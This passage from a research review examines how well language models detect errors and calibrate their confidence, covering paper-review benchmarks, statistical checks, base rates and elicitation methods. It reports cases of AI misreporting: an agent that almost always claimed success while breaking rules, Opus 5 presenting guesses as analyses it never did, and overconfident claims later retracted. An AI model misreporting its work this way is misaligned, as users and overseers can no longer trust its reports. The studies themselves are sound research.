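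The results differ from SPOT's mainly because only the radiology study recorded the models' stated confidence. The task matters too, because SPOT requires a search through a long paper for a fault that could be anywhere, whereas a radiology report averages 184 words and needs only a yes or no. With the prompt that asked for confidence, the radiology models caught 77% to 94% of the altered reports. Their settings made them give practically the same answer every time, so SPOT's formula would have given them an average "confidence" of about 0.77 to 0.94, simply matching the share of errors they found.

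Differences between the models are the least likely explanation. SPOT's open-weight models scored lowest on its measure, so using open-weight models in the radiology study should have made the contrast smaller. To settle the question, someone would have to ask the same models to give a probability for every error they report in SPOT's papers.

### Errors planted on purpose

Collecting acknowledged errors takes a lot of work, so most newer benchmarks use planted ones. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started with papers accepted at a machine learning conference. A model listed each paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that one of them no longer held. The researchers discarded errors that looked too easy and any that the same model could find in the altered paper. This left 713 papers with one planted error each, 448 altered by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 by GPT-5.

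Five models then returned up to ten suspect passages per paper, with the most serious first.

| | Error in the first three passages | Error in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The order of the passages roughly indicates the model's confidence. When GPT-5 found the error, the error was in its first three passages about half the time. A random order would put it there 30% of the time if GPT-5 always returned ten passages and only one concerned the error. GPT-5's ranking was probably better than chance, but a reader who stopped after three passages would have missed about half of the errors it found. Gemini's proportion was higher, but this may only be because it returned fewer passages.

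Planted errors make it easy to compare models because their location and explanation are known. Human reviewers also agreed that most of them were real errors (53 of 59 for Gemini and 57 of 59 for GPT-5). But the 39% doesn't measure the share of ordinary errors that GPT-5 would find. GPT-5 had generated 9,154 errors, and only 7% survived the filters, partly because GPT-5 had found so many of them itself.

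Planted errors may also differ from natural ones in a way that no filter removes. When someone alters a sound paper, the rest of the text still fits the original version, and the contradiction reveals the error. Authors who make a mistake usually believe it, so the rest of their paper is likely to agree with it. The radiology study allows a small comparison. On altered reports, its best specialised network caught 97% of errors, and Llama, with its best prompt, caught 85%. On seven reports that radiologists had later corrected themselves, the network and Llama each caught four of the seven.

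### Results from 2026

Newer models find many more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 of them, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. For the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This is a serious gap for methodological faults, since a paper with leaked test data may not mention how the data was divided.

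In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found 71% of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine learning papers. Open-weight reviewers found fewer than 5% of even the blatant errors. The coding agent Claude Code found 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by writing small scripts to check the numbers.

Progress on SPOT is harder to judge. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a recall above 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, against SPOT's original best of 21.1%. However, Google used only the 29 proof errors in mathematics and computer science papers, and cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable. A closer comparison is with o3, which found 34% of all SPOT's proof errors in a single run, so the improvement is real but smaller than the gap between the first two figures.

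The wording of a request can also affect how many faults a model finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested an older model, Pixtral-Large, on 145 verified errors. When the prompt asked the model to verify the paper instead of just reviewing it, its detection rate rose from 14% to 25% in one condition and from 18% to 25% in the other. So if a model asked for a general review mentions no faults, that is weak evidence that there are none.

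These detection rates don't show how far to trust a reported error, because Litvak did not measure false alarms. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes a test on 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues. Most of these came from corrections that the preprints' authors made in later versions, which in effect confirmed the issues. The test did not penalize extra reports. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper and the other models 2 to 7, but the papers had only 3.6 known issues on average. Even if Astra had found every known issue, roughly three quarters of its reports would have concerned something else. Some of those may be real errors that the preprints' authors never noticed, but someone would have to check the reports to find out how many.

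### When the tests pass

A probabilistic program is a statistical model, written as code, that describes how the data could have arisen. Standard software then estimates the unknown quantities. The program can run without errors and still be wrong, as in the example with the accident counts. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 14 types of misspecification and created 200 faulty programs with matching data.

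The unit tests caught none of the benchmark's faulty programs. The tests checked only whether a program compiles, runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and all the faulty programs do. A programmer could write stricter tests, but would first have to suspect what might be wrong.

Statistical checks did much better. One of them uses the fitted model to simulate new datasets and compares these with the real data. Let *T* be some summary, such as the standard deviation or the number of zeros, *y* the real data and *ỹ* a simulated dataset. The check computes

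$$u=P\big(T(\tilde{y})\ge T(y)\big),\qquad p_T=\min(u,\,1-u)$$

and raises an alarm if *p_T* is below 0.01. In the accident example, the Poisson model would produce datasets with a variance nearly always between 2 and 6, so the real variance of 12 would set off the alarm. Combined with checks on the fitting process and on data held back from it, this method caught 88% of the faulty programs, with false alarms on 2% of the sound ones. That version had a correct program for comparison. Without one, it caught between 62% and 78%.

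Xu and colleagues then asked 15 language models to repair four faults that nobody could spot from the code alone. The models were given the results of the statistical checks, given no results, or told that all tests had passed. The researchers call the check results "calibration feedback", meaning the calibration of the statistical model's predictions, not of the language model's confidence.

| Feedback | All models (228 attempts) | GPT-5.1 (12) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (12) |
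|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the statistical checks | 46% | 92% | 100% |
| No results | 36% | 33% | 75% |
| "All tests passed" | 27% | 33% | 25% |

The differences between the overall rates are statistically significant. The results for individual models are much less certain, and not all of them follow the pattern. In the paper's results, two Gemini 2.5 models repaired more programs when told that the tests had passed than when given no test feedback, which contradicts its statement that feedback was never better than none.

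Xu and colleagues conclude that a passed test creates "false confidence". This is plausible, but they did not ask the models how confident they were. The prompt without results also wasn't neutral, since it stated that the program might be misspecified and asked for a corrected version. Part of the drop from 36% to 27% may come from losing that hint. A model shown only favorable results may also treat them as an instruction to leave the program alone.

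A passed test is evidence that a program is sound only if a faulty program would be less likely to pass. Suppose 70% of programs are sound. For ordinary bugs, a good test suite might pass every sound program and only 20% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 programs, 70 sound and 6 faulty ones then pass, so a pass raises the probability that a program is sound from 70% to 92%. But if the faults are misspecified statistical models, which the tests don't check for, and every faulty program passes too, the probability stays at 70%. A language model that has learned from ordinary software that passing code usually works, and so is 92% confident here as well, would be overconfident by 22 percentage points.

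When nine models wrote probabilistic programs from neutral descriptions, between 15% and 47% of the programs that ran were misspecified. For 98 of these programs, written by seven of the more capable models, the statistical checks led to a successful repair in 84% of cases. A code review by another language model did so in 71%, and a message that all tests had passed did so in 36%.

Statistical checks can also miss some faults. Xu and colleagues point out that two programs can predict the same data while assuming opposite directions of cause and effect, so no check on the predictions can tell them apart. A comparison with held-back data would miss leakage if that data had leaked too.

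### How many flagged claims are really faulty

A reviewer's alarms can be mostly false even if the reviewer is good at detecting faults. Suppose 5% of the claims in a set of papers are faulty, and a reviewer catches 80% of the faulty claims but also flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are faulty and the reviewer flags 40 of them. The reviewer also flags 95 of the 950 sound claims. Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30%. In general, with a share *f* of faulty claims, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *a*,

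$$P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{d\,f}{d\,f+a\,(1-f)}$$

A reviewer who states every flag without hedging would be overconfident by 70 points, because only 30% of the flags are right. Catching every fault would raise that share only to 34%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would instead raise it to 68%. A reviewer can often lower the false-alarm rate by reporting only the stronger suspicions, but will then miss more faults. Of the 865 claims that the reviewer does not flag, only 10 are faulty.

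The same problem affects the search for mislabelled data, and it makes results look better on benchmarks with many planted errors than in everyday use. In the radiology study, Llama with its best prompt caught 84.6% of the altered reports and flagged 14.2% of the unaltered ones. A specialised six-layer network caught 94.7% and flagged 5.8%. The table shows what share of each model's flags would be right at different base rates of errors.

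| Share of faulty cases | Reviewer in the example | Llama 3.3 | Specialised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6% | 14% |
| 5% | 30% | 24% | 46% |
| 20% | 67% | 60% | 80% |
| 74%, as in the radiology test | 96% | 94% | 98% |

In the test, 94% of Llama's flags were right, so its high confidence would have looked almost justified. Warr and colleagues cite an estimate that 3% to 5% of radiological interpretations contain an error. If 5% did, less than a quarter of Llama's flags would be right. The real share of correct flags could be even lower, because many of those errors are misreadings of the scan, which do not make a report's conclusion contradict its findings.

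A wrong idea of the base rate can also make a model's probabilities too low. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a particular drug reduces a gene's activity in one type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol told true hypotheses from false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

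The models' probabilities were too low on average, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. This is different from general caution, because a model that gives a true hypothesis a probability of 10% is 90% sure that it is false. The models may have assumed that most such hypotheses fail, which would be sensible in a laboratory, but half of the hypotheses in the study were true by design. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made them worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones. The models also tended to change their estimates by more than new results justified.

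## How missing domain knowledge produces misplaced confidence

The models in Igoe and colleagues' study may have been wrong because they lacked one fact, the share of hypotheses that were true. Most diagnoses depend on many such facts. Lacking one of them may not lower a model's confidence, and sometimes raises it.

### Three kinds of missing knowledge

In an invented case, an analyst at a book wholesaler sees that recorded sales fell 40% in January and asks a model why. The model answers that the nightly import dropped some rows. That is a sensible first guess, but the true cause could be something the model doesn't know about.

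The fact may be missing from the model's training data. Suppose the newest version of the accounting program, released after that data ends, counts a sale when the customer pays instead of when the books leave the warehouse. Many of January's sales would then appear in later months.

The model may also lack local knowledge. On 1 January, the wholesaler moved its two largest customers to a different billing system. The model could not have learned this from general training, and nobody mentioned it in the conversation.

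The model may also lack knowledge of what is normal in a particular trade. For example, bookshops can often return stock that they didn't sell at Christmas. If the wholesaler records these returns as negative sales, its sales figures fall steeply every January even though nothing is wrong.

Documentation would give the model information about the accounting program, and a colleague could explain the billing system. Knowledge of what is normal in a trade is harder to supply, because people who have it rarely think to mention it. An analyst with ten years at the wholesaler would have known what was normal there and wouldn't have asked about January.

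### How ignorance can raise confidence

The argument that such gaps produce misplaced confidence assumes that a model's confidence in an explanation depends partly on how familiar and coherent the explanation seems. It also assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge will fail to consider some rival explanations and have no sign that it missed them. If both assumptions are true, a model that knows less about a domain won't necessarily be less confident in its diagnoses.

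As with system failures, the probability of a cause missing from the list goes to the causes on it. Suppose the fall in sales has exactly one main cause, and someone with all the relevant knowledge would give these probabilities: 20% for dropped rows, 10% for a real fall in demand, 10% for the accounting program, 35% for the billing system and 25% for returned books. If the causes a model doesn't know have a combined probability of *m*, its confidence in a cause *h* that it does know becomes

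$$\frac{P(h\mid E)}{1-m}$$

where *E* stands for the observations, as before.

| What the model doesn't know about | Causes it considers | Confidence in dropped rows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 20% |
| The accounting program | 4 | 22% |
| The accounting program and the billing system | 3 | 36% |
| The accounting program, the billing system and the returns | 2 | 67% |

The model becomes more confident in the same diagnosis when it knows fewer of the possible causes. The arithmetic in the last row is correct for the two causes considered, but the result is 47 percentage points too high. Language models may not weigh causes this way, but the calculation shows that even a perfect reasoner would be overconfident if its list of causes were too short.

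A careful reasoner would reserve some probability for causes it hasn't thought of. In the last row that probability should be 70%. The wholesaler can't work that out from the sales figures, but could estimate it from earlier cases by counting how often the true cause was missing from the model's list. Giving the model the missing causes also helps, which is one reason to retrieve past incidents, as PACE-LM does.

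### Whether familiarity raises confidence

A model's confidence in an answer can change even when the answer stays the same. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in identical answers from a user. Confidence was up to 26% higher for their own answers, and correctness can't explain the difference because the wording was the same. However, the experiment varied who had given the answer, not how familiar it seemed, so it is only indirect evidence that familiarity affects confidence.

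Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case in which a user was changing the software that determines which customers can use which models. Opus 4.8 proposed solving the problem with an existing function whose name sounded relevant. But the function only interprets an existing list of permissions, and the user needed a way to create that list. The user explained this, and the model read the source code and agreed. It then included the function again in its sample code, a diagram and its final explanation. The model already had the missing fact by then, so ignorance can't explain the later mistakes. It may have kept returning to the function because the name still fitted the problem.

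In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes using other Claude models to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes. The clearest worrying pattern was that Opus 5 gave confident final answers that its reasoning didn't support, mostly in mathematics. In one episode, for which the card shows the model's private reasoning, Opus 5 had to solve a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a cube. It reasoned that the typical answer to this kind of puzzle is B, noted that it couldn't see the drawing clearly, and chose B. Its reply then described how the diagonals on the faces must meet, although it had never done that analysis.

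In this episode, the model chose B because the puzzle looked familiar, but it treated B as a guess in its private reasoning and expressed certainty only in the reply. Training that rewards a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance might also produce a confident reply, so the example doesn't show that familiarity itself raised the model's confidence.

A direct test would vary only how familiar the material is to the model. For instance, researchers could take a log that supports a diagnosis and replace the names of well-known programs with invented ones. If the diagnosis doesn't depend on anything particular to those programs, the evidence for it stays equally strong. A drop in the model's confidence would then show that the confidence had depended on the familiar names.

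### Signs that knowledge is missing

Models do carry internal signs of what they don't know, so the second premise is false as a general rule. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many separate patterns. They found that some of these patterns indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, and that manipulating them affects whether the model refuses to answer. They had trained the autoencoders on a base model, which had not yet been trained to chat, but the patterns had the same effect in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have made use of an existing mechanism.

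Newer models often decline to answer when they don't know something. On each of four sets of factual questions, answered without internet access, Opus 4.8 gave the smallest share of wrong answers of six Claude models. According to Anthropic, this was mainly because it declined to answer when it was uncertain, not because it knew more of the answers. The trend partly reversed with Opus 5. On one of these benchmarks, its accuracy was 11% higher than that of Opus 4.8, but its rate of wrong answers was also 6% higher. Opus 5 knew more, but it was also less likely to decline when it didn't know the answer, since both rates can rise together only if a model declines fewer questions.

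A model's internal activity can also show signs of ignorance that don't appear in its answer. Anthropic examined Opus 5 with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. It repeatedly found cases where the model made up facts and its internal activity represented them as fabricated. There are no figures on how often this happens. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, and the investigation was looking for this kind of mismatch.

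But these signs may not help much with diagnosis. A question about an unknown athlete contains a name that the model can fail to recognise. The wholesaler's analyst asks about sales, January and an import, which are familiar to any model, and doesn't mention the second billing system, so the prompt contains no unfamiliar name to set off the signal. Ferrando and colleagues' examples are athletes and films, and their result doesn't show whether models have a similar signal when a list of causes is too short.

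The same difference limits what one can conclude from tests with incomplete prompts. Anthropic gave its models 500 prompts that refer to something missing, such as an attachment the user forgot to include. A model answers well if it asks for the missing item. Opus 4.8 scored slightly below its predecessor, Opus 4.7, though the difference could be due to chance. Such a prompt mentions the missing item, whereas the analyst's question looks complete.

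The premise is therefore better limited to possible causes that nobody has mentioned. A model often has some sign that a name in the question is unfamiliar, but it's hard to see what would alert it to an unmentioned cause it doesn't know about.

### Confidence in rare programming languages

If a model's confidence doesn't track its knowledge, the model should be most overconfident in the subjects it knows least. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* looked for this pattern in programming. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their performance.

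Six models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, from Python to the little-used Ceylon. One question was which types of Perl variable have a dollar sign in front. The models, all now well behind the best, were GPT-4o, o1, Phi-3, Phi-4, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral and a 70-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek. Most languages had 1,000 questions, but some had far fewer, such as Ceylon with 90.

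The study measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, the model gave a number from 0 to 1 with each answer. For relative confidence, it was given two questions at a time and chose the one it was more confident of answering. The researchers then turned these choices into a score for each question, using rating systems of the kind applied to chess players, and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

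According to the study, its graphs show that models were most overconfident in programming languages where they did badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and were better calibrated or even underconfident in Python and JavaScript. Weak models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were more overconfident than GPT-4o.

The statistics in the tables don't clearly support the study's main claim that overconfidence is worst where performance is worst. They relate true performance to a quantity labelled "AC − RC", apparently absolute confidence minus relative confidence, instead of confidence minus accuracy. The rank correlation is 0.775, whereas the claim implies a negative one. The study also states, when discussing these figures, that overestimation is higher where models perform better, which contradicts the claim.

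One table also gives exactly the same correlations and *p*-values for the comparison across languages as for the comparison across models. A *p*-value of 0.00000002 is possible for 37 languages but not for six models. Six items can be ranked in 6! = 720 ways, so even a perfect rank correlation has a two-sided *p*-value of

$$\frac{2}{720}\approx0.003$$

The figures for the models must therefore be a mistake. The study repeated the analysis with models in different personas, with reworded prompts and with more random sampling, and obtained correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. These correlations use the same "AC − RC" and have the same problem. Another table relates the popularity of languages to the models' confidence, but confidence alone doesn't show whether the models are overconfident.

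Relative confidence also has a weakness when used to compare models. In a standard chess rating system, one player gains the points the other loses, so the average rating stays the same. If the researchers rescaled each model's scores separately, the average would usually end up near the middle of the scale, whatever the model's ability. A model that answers 30% of questions correctly would then look overconfident by about 20 points, and one that answers 80% correctly would look underconfident by about 30. This could explain why the study found hints of underconfidence in the best models only with the relative measure.

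### The same pattern from a narrow range of numbers

The graphs of absolute confidence remain, but they may have a simpler explanation. Models tend to give one of a few high confidence values. If a model always gives 85%, but answers 90% of the Python questions and 50% of the Ceylon questions correctly, it is underconfident by 5 points in Python and overconfident by 35 in Ceylon.

More generally, let *a* be the model's accuracy in a language and suppose that its average stated confidence there is *c*₀ + *ba*. Its overconfidence is then

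$$(c_0+ba)-a=c_0-(1-b)\,a$$

Whenever *b* is less than 1, overconfidence is greatest where accuracy is lowest, even if the model has no special defect in detecting its own incompetence. A model that always reports 85% confidence has a *b* of 0. A model whose confidence falls only half as much as its accuracy in difficult languages has a *b* of 0.5 and shows a weaker form of the pattern.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average and most overconfident on hard tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. Missing rival explanations could account for the overconfidence on hard tests but not the underconfidence on easy ones, whereas confidence that changes too little between hard and easy tests would produce both.

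Regression to the mean can also contribute. A model was probably unlucky in some of the languages where it scored worst, and bad luck lowers measured accuracy without lowering stated confidence. For a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 90 questions and 1.4 with 1,000. Luck could explain a few points of apparent overconfidence in Ceylon but is very unlikely to explain thirty. Researchers could remove this effect by using half of the questions to rank the languages and the other half to measure overconfidence. The Dunning-Kruger study does not settle whether its result is purely statistical.

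The cause makes little difference to a user at first. Someone who gets the same "85%" for Ceylon as for Python will trust the Ceylon answer too much, whether the model lacks insight or habitually says 85%. The argument concludes only this much, so the objection doesn't refute it, though it does show that this pattern alone is not enough to establish how the misplaced confidence arises.

The study mentions that learning a skill includes learning to judge how well one is doing, which could explain misplaced confidence in models as well as people. This would fit the second premise, since an analyst who doesn't know about returned books can't explain the January figures or see what is wrong with someone else's explanation. Comparing different ways of training a model could test the idea, but the study leaves that to other researchers.

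Missing domain knowledge doesn't fully explain misplaced confidence, because the most knowledgeable models aren't always the best calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models by asking for their confidence and computing a Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than the benchmark's baseline for calibrated random guessing.

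### An unknown tool, a wrong example and misleading code

Anthropic tests how its models behave when they lack a fact. In one test, the user asks for the exact command for a command-line tool that wasn't in the model's training data. The model can't look anything up, so the only right answer is that it doesn't know. In a second version, the user quotes a teammate's subtly wrong example, and the model has tools to check it. The model fails if it confirms the example.

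Opus 4.8 came close to a perfect score in both versions. Anthropic describes this as more than a ten-fold improvement over Opus 4.7. That probably refers to the rate of wrong answers in the first version, because the second is scored from 0 to 5, and a ten-fold rise to nearly 5 would mean Opus 4.7 had scored less than 0.5.

A third test uses small programs that Anthropic designed to mislead. For example, one function might request a waiting time of 120 seconds, while another silently limits it to 30. The model has to say how long the wait will be. If it relies on the names of the functions and variables, it will say 120. To get the right answer, 30, it has to follow the value through several files. Opus 4.7 answered 25% of these questions wrongly, and Opus 4.8 answered all of them correctly.

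Only the test without tools requires a model to recognise that it doesn't know something. In the other two, the missing fact is available, and a model can pass by always checking, even when it has no doubt. Always checking is a useful habit when diagnosing problems, but it depends on knowing which fact to check, and in all three tests the question makes that obvious.

In ordinary work, the fact that determines whether a model is right may come up only in passing. The same card describes an engineer who asked Opus 4.8 to add a label to the Claude app showing the user's chosen dictation language. The model added the label to the main chat screen but not to the Claude Code screen, because it assumed without checking that Claude Code had "no account language picker". In its summary, the model mentioned the omission and offered to change it as a design choice, so the engineer had no reason to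 suspect a factual error. When the engineer asked why it had skipped Claude Code, the model checked and found that dictation there does use a language.

The model could have quickly checked whether Claude Code has a language setting, and the same model made no mistakes with the misleading code. The likely difference is that nobody had asked it about the setting. It needed the answer only to decide how much to build, and it treated a reasonable guess as fact.

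Anthropic repeated part of this testing with Opus 5. In a similar task, a teammate again supplies a command that wouldn't work, and the model should read the documentation before running anything that could change the system. Opus 5 scored close to the maximum. The card doesn't report results for the version without tools. It also reuses the name "lazy investigation", previously given to the misleading programs, for a different test. The model has to find out why a job is failing, and confusing evidence could lead it to take a healthy computer out of service.

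Opus 5 made the right decision in every case of the new test. But the right decision was always to do nothing, so a model can also do well by being too cautious. Anthropic says this is why Opus 4.7 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5, a much more capable model. So the result can't show whether Opus 5 would have matched Opus 4.8 on the misleading programs.

People who tried Opus 5 before its release had a less favourable impression. Anthropic staff complained that it made overconfident and unsupported claims, which it often retracted later with theatrical apologies, and outside users reported much the same. The review of training episodes also found cases in which the model relied on its memory of how a system or library behaves, with no way to verify it. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of this part of the card with internal records, and Mythos 5 judged that the draft understated how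 often Opus 5 made confident claims and then retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft and plans new measures of overconfidence.

### Code that runs and rules that it breaks

A programmer who forgets a bracket gets an error message, but a purchaser who orders from the wrong supplier may not find out for months. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) examined how this difference affects agents. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program businesses use to record sales, stock, purchases and staff. An agent based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, had to carry out business tasks by writing and running its own code. The tasks covered 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty, and a separate program checked the company's database after each attempt.

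In one task, a customer needs 40 office chairs within seven days and has a budget of $12,000, or $300 per chair. The company must keep a gross margin of at least 25%, so each chair can cost it no more than $225. Code that orders parts for $240 per chair exceeds that limit, but it runs as smoothly as code that orders them for $200, and Odoo accepts both orders.

With Sonnet 4.5, the agent scored above 80% on the ten easy scenarios. In the harder ones, which required five or more decisions under five or more constraints, it began to break rules. One rule was to buy only from American vendors. The database contained every vendor's country, but the agent's code checked whether the vendor's name included a word such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". The agent either didn't know that a vendor's name doesn't tell you where it is based, which is obvious to anyone who works in purchasing, or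 failed to apply that knowledge.

In another scenario, the agent had to write off circuit boards damaged by condensation. The boards were in the warehouse with all the others, but the agent assumed from the water damage that they had been in a fridge, which the company didn't have. It searched for stock in the fridge, found none and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. An empty fridge would have given the same result, so the search couldn't expose the mistake, but a list of the company's storage locations would have.

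The agent "almost always reported success", whether its solution was good or bad. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback it received. It got an error at once when it misspelled a field name, but none when it broke a business rule. They suspect that training on code makes this worse, because that training usually counts a program as a success if it runs and passes its tests. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also don't say how often the agent reported success after a failure, and they didn't ask it for the probability that it had succeeded.

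If the code fails, the company can infer that the order has probably not gone through, but once the code runs, it knows little about whether the order follows its rules. The unit tests in Xu and colleagues' study couldn't detect a misspecified statistical model for the same reason. The company can program Odoo to reject orders from vendors with a foreign address, so that this mistake also produces an error. However, Ivanov and colleagues point out that such safeguards deal with one kind of failure at a time. Someone also has to know the rule and think to write it down, and nobody would have done that for the fact that there is no fridge.

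## Asking for a confidence and correcting it afterwards

When an agent reports success after nearly every task, as one did in the Odoo study, its reports don't let the user tell good work from bad. The user can instead ask the model for the probability that its diagnosis is right, and can correct these probabilities after learning whether enough of the diagnoses were right.

### A number on request

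The simplest method is to ask the model how likely its diagnosis is to be correct, from 0 to 100. As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recount, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that chat models' stated numbers were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues then found that the stated numbers tended to be too high, possibly because models imitate how people express confidence.

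Newer results fit both findings. In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on mathematics problems. Average ECE was 0.35 for stated confidence and 0.42 for average token probability. The token-probability ECE stayed between 0.37 and 0.45 although accuracy ranged from 9% to 89%, which suggests that the researchers scored equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. On such a mixture, a model that always said "85%" would have an ECE of 0.35.

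A request for a confidence should name an outcome that someone can check. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), for example, asks for the model's confidence that a program will pass all its tests. For a diagnosis, the user has to say whether the confidence refers to the problem's location, its cause or the proposed fix. It may be better to ask for the confidence in a separate message, because Li and colleagues cite evidence that requesting it together with the solution can change a model's reasoning and lower its accuracy in mathematics.

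Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models the four options of each multiple-choice question one at a time and compared three ways of asking how sure the model was of each option. Averaged over the models in their normal chat format, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29 for P(True), 0.50 for words from "very low" to "very high", and 0.61 for a percentage. Three of every four options were wrong by design, so high confidence raised ECE more than it would in ordinary use. But P(True) did badly in Müller and colleagues' tests, so the best way of asking may depend on the task.

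### Criticism before the number

The bug-hunting prompt for patches, which has the model look for faults before giving a verdict, lowered confidence but did not clearly improve discrimination. *CritiCal* (2025) tested a related prompt, in which the model critiques its own confidence and then revises it. Training a model on written critiques worked significantly better than this prompt.

The user can also ask about the evidence instead of the answer. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) studies tasks where the model receives hints over several turns. For one of its questions, the model can give even a correct guess low confidence if the hints have not ruled out the other candidates. PACE-LM's evidence score works similarly. A programmer with a flaky test could ask whether the log rules out an expired cache entry before asking how likely a race condition is.

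### Several causes, and none of them

Asking for several causes with a probability for each should make a model consider rival explanations. However, one prompt in *BAS* (2026), an evaluation of stated confidence on short questions, asks for the most likely answers and requires their confidences to add up to 1. If used to diagnose a failing program, such a prompt would leave no probability for unlisted causes, unless the list had an entry for "none of these".

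Models don't always use such an entry. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tests models that attach a probability to every option on a list. When the right diagnosis wasn't on the list, only GPT-6 Luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and one run of Laya chose "None of the above". If forced to choose a listed diagnosis, models in six of the nine set-ups would have passed a 0.90 threshold with a wrong one. The test is small and medical, but it would be easy to repeat with software by removing the true cause from a list of possible causes.

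Even when the right diagnosis is on the list, its probability can be misleading. *Aletheia* (2026), a system that suggests diagnoses to clinicians in places with few resources, had an ECE of 0.275 and was worst calibrated for the most dangerous conditions. Its interface therefore ranks the candidates, with a bar and a severity label, rather than using the probabilities as the main signal. Users can decide from a ranking what to check first, but not whether the first candidate is worth checking.

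A model can also list several candidates without properly comparing them. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) analysed 640 attempts by a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the root causes of 80 incidents. The model examined at least two candidates in every attempt. But in 76% of attempts it justified its choice by a large anomaly score, even though the component with the largest anomaly may only be showing a symptom. In 66%, it attributed another component's signal to the component it chose.

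Offering the options side by side can make a model compare them. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) compared four ways of getting a model to judge small claims in reasoning questions. A paired multiple-choice question performed best overall on both of the paper's benchmarks, ahead of separate true-or-false questions, repeated sampling and asking the model to state a number. The claims were not about faults in software or data, so the result is only weak evidence about diagnosis.

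### Agreement among repeated diagnoses

Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that combining a model's answers to differently worded prompts improves calibration, according to *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026). Agreement among a model's answers has been a less reliable sign of correctness for bugs. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) sent each bug to a model 13 times. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 reached a median consistency of 100% but got worse at finding the faulty lines.

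In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) had four open-weight coding models write up to ten programs for each task and measured how similar the programs were. Similarity only weakly predicted which programs would fail, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.63. This may be partly because how alike two programs look is an unreliable guide to whether they behave the same way.

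More samples helped only up to a point. Each model wrote 50 programs for each of 378 short Python tasks. Depending on the model, all 50 programs failed for about 45 to 90 tasks, and most of the other tasks were solved reliably. Users also can't tell from sampling which of the 50 programs to trust.

Disagreement between models may be more informative. Li and colleagues have two models predict each token of the same written solution, then count the tokens where their predictions strongly diverge. Confidence starts at 95% and falls by 9 percentage points for each divergent token, to a minimum of 5%. The resulting confidence had an average ECE of 0.13. Counts from two outside models also reduced the ECE of DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence from 0.32–0.40 to 0.14–0.16. All these tests used mathematics problems.

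### Rating one's own patch

A model's rating of a patch can depend on where the patch appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench problems that an older model had failed to solve. The benchmark's tests determined which patches worked, and the models rated each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale.

| Where the patch appeared | AUROC of the ratings |
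|---|---|
| In the user's message, in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In the model's own previous message | 0.92 |
| In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

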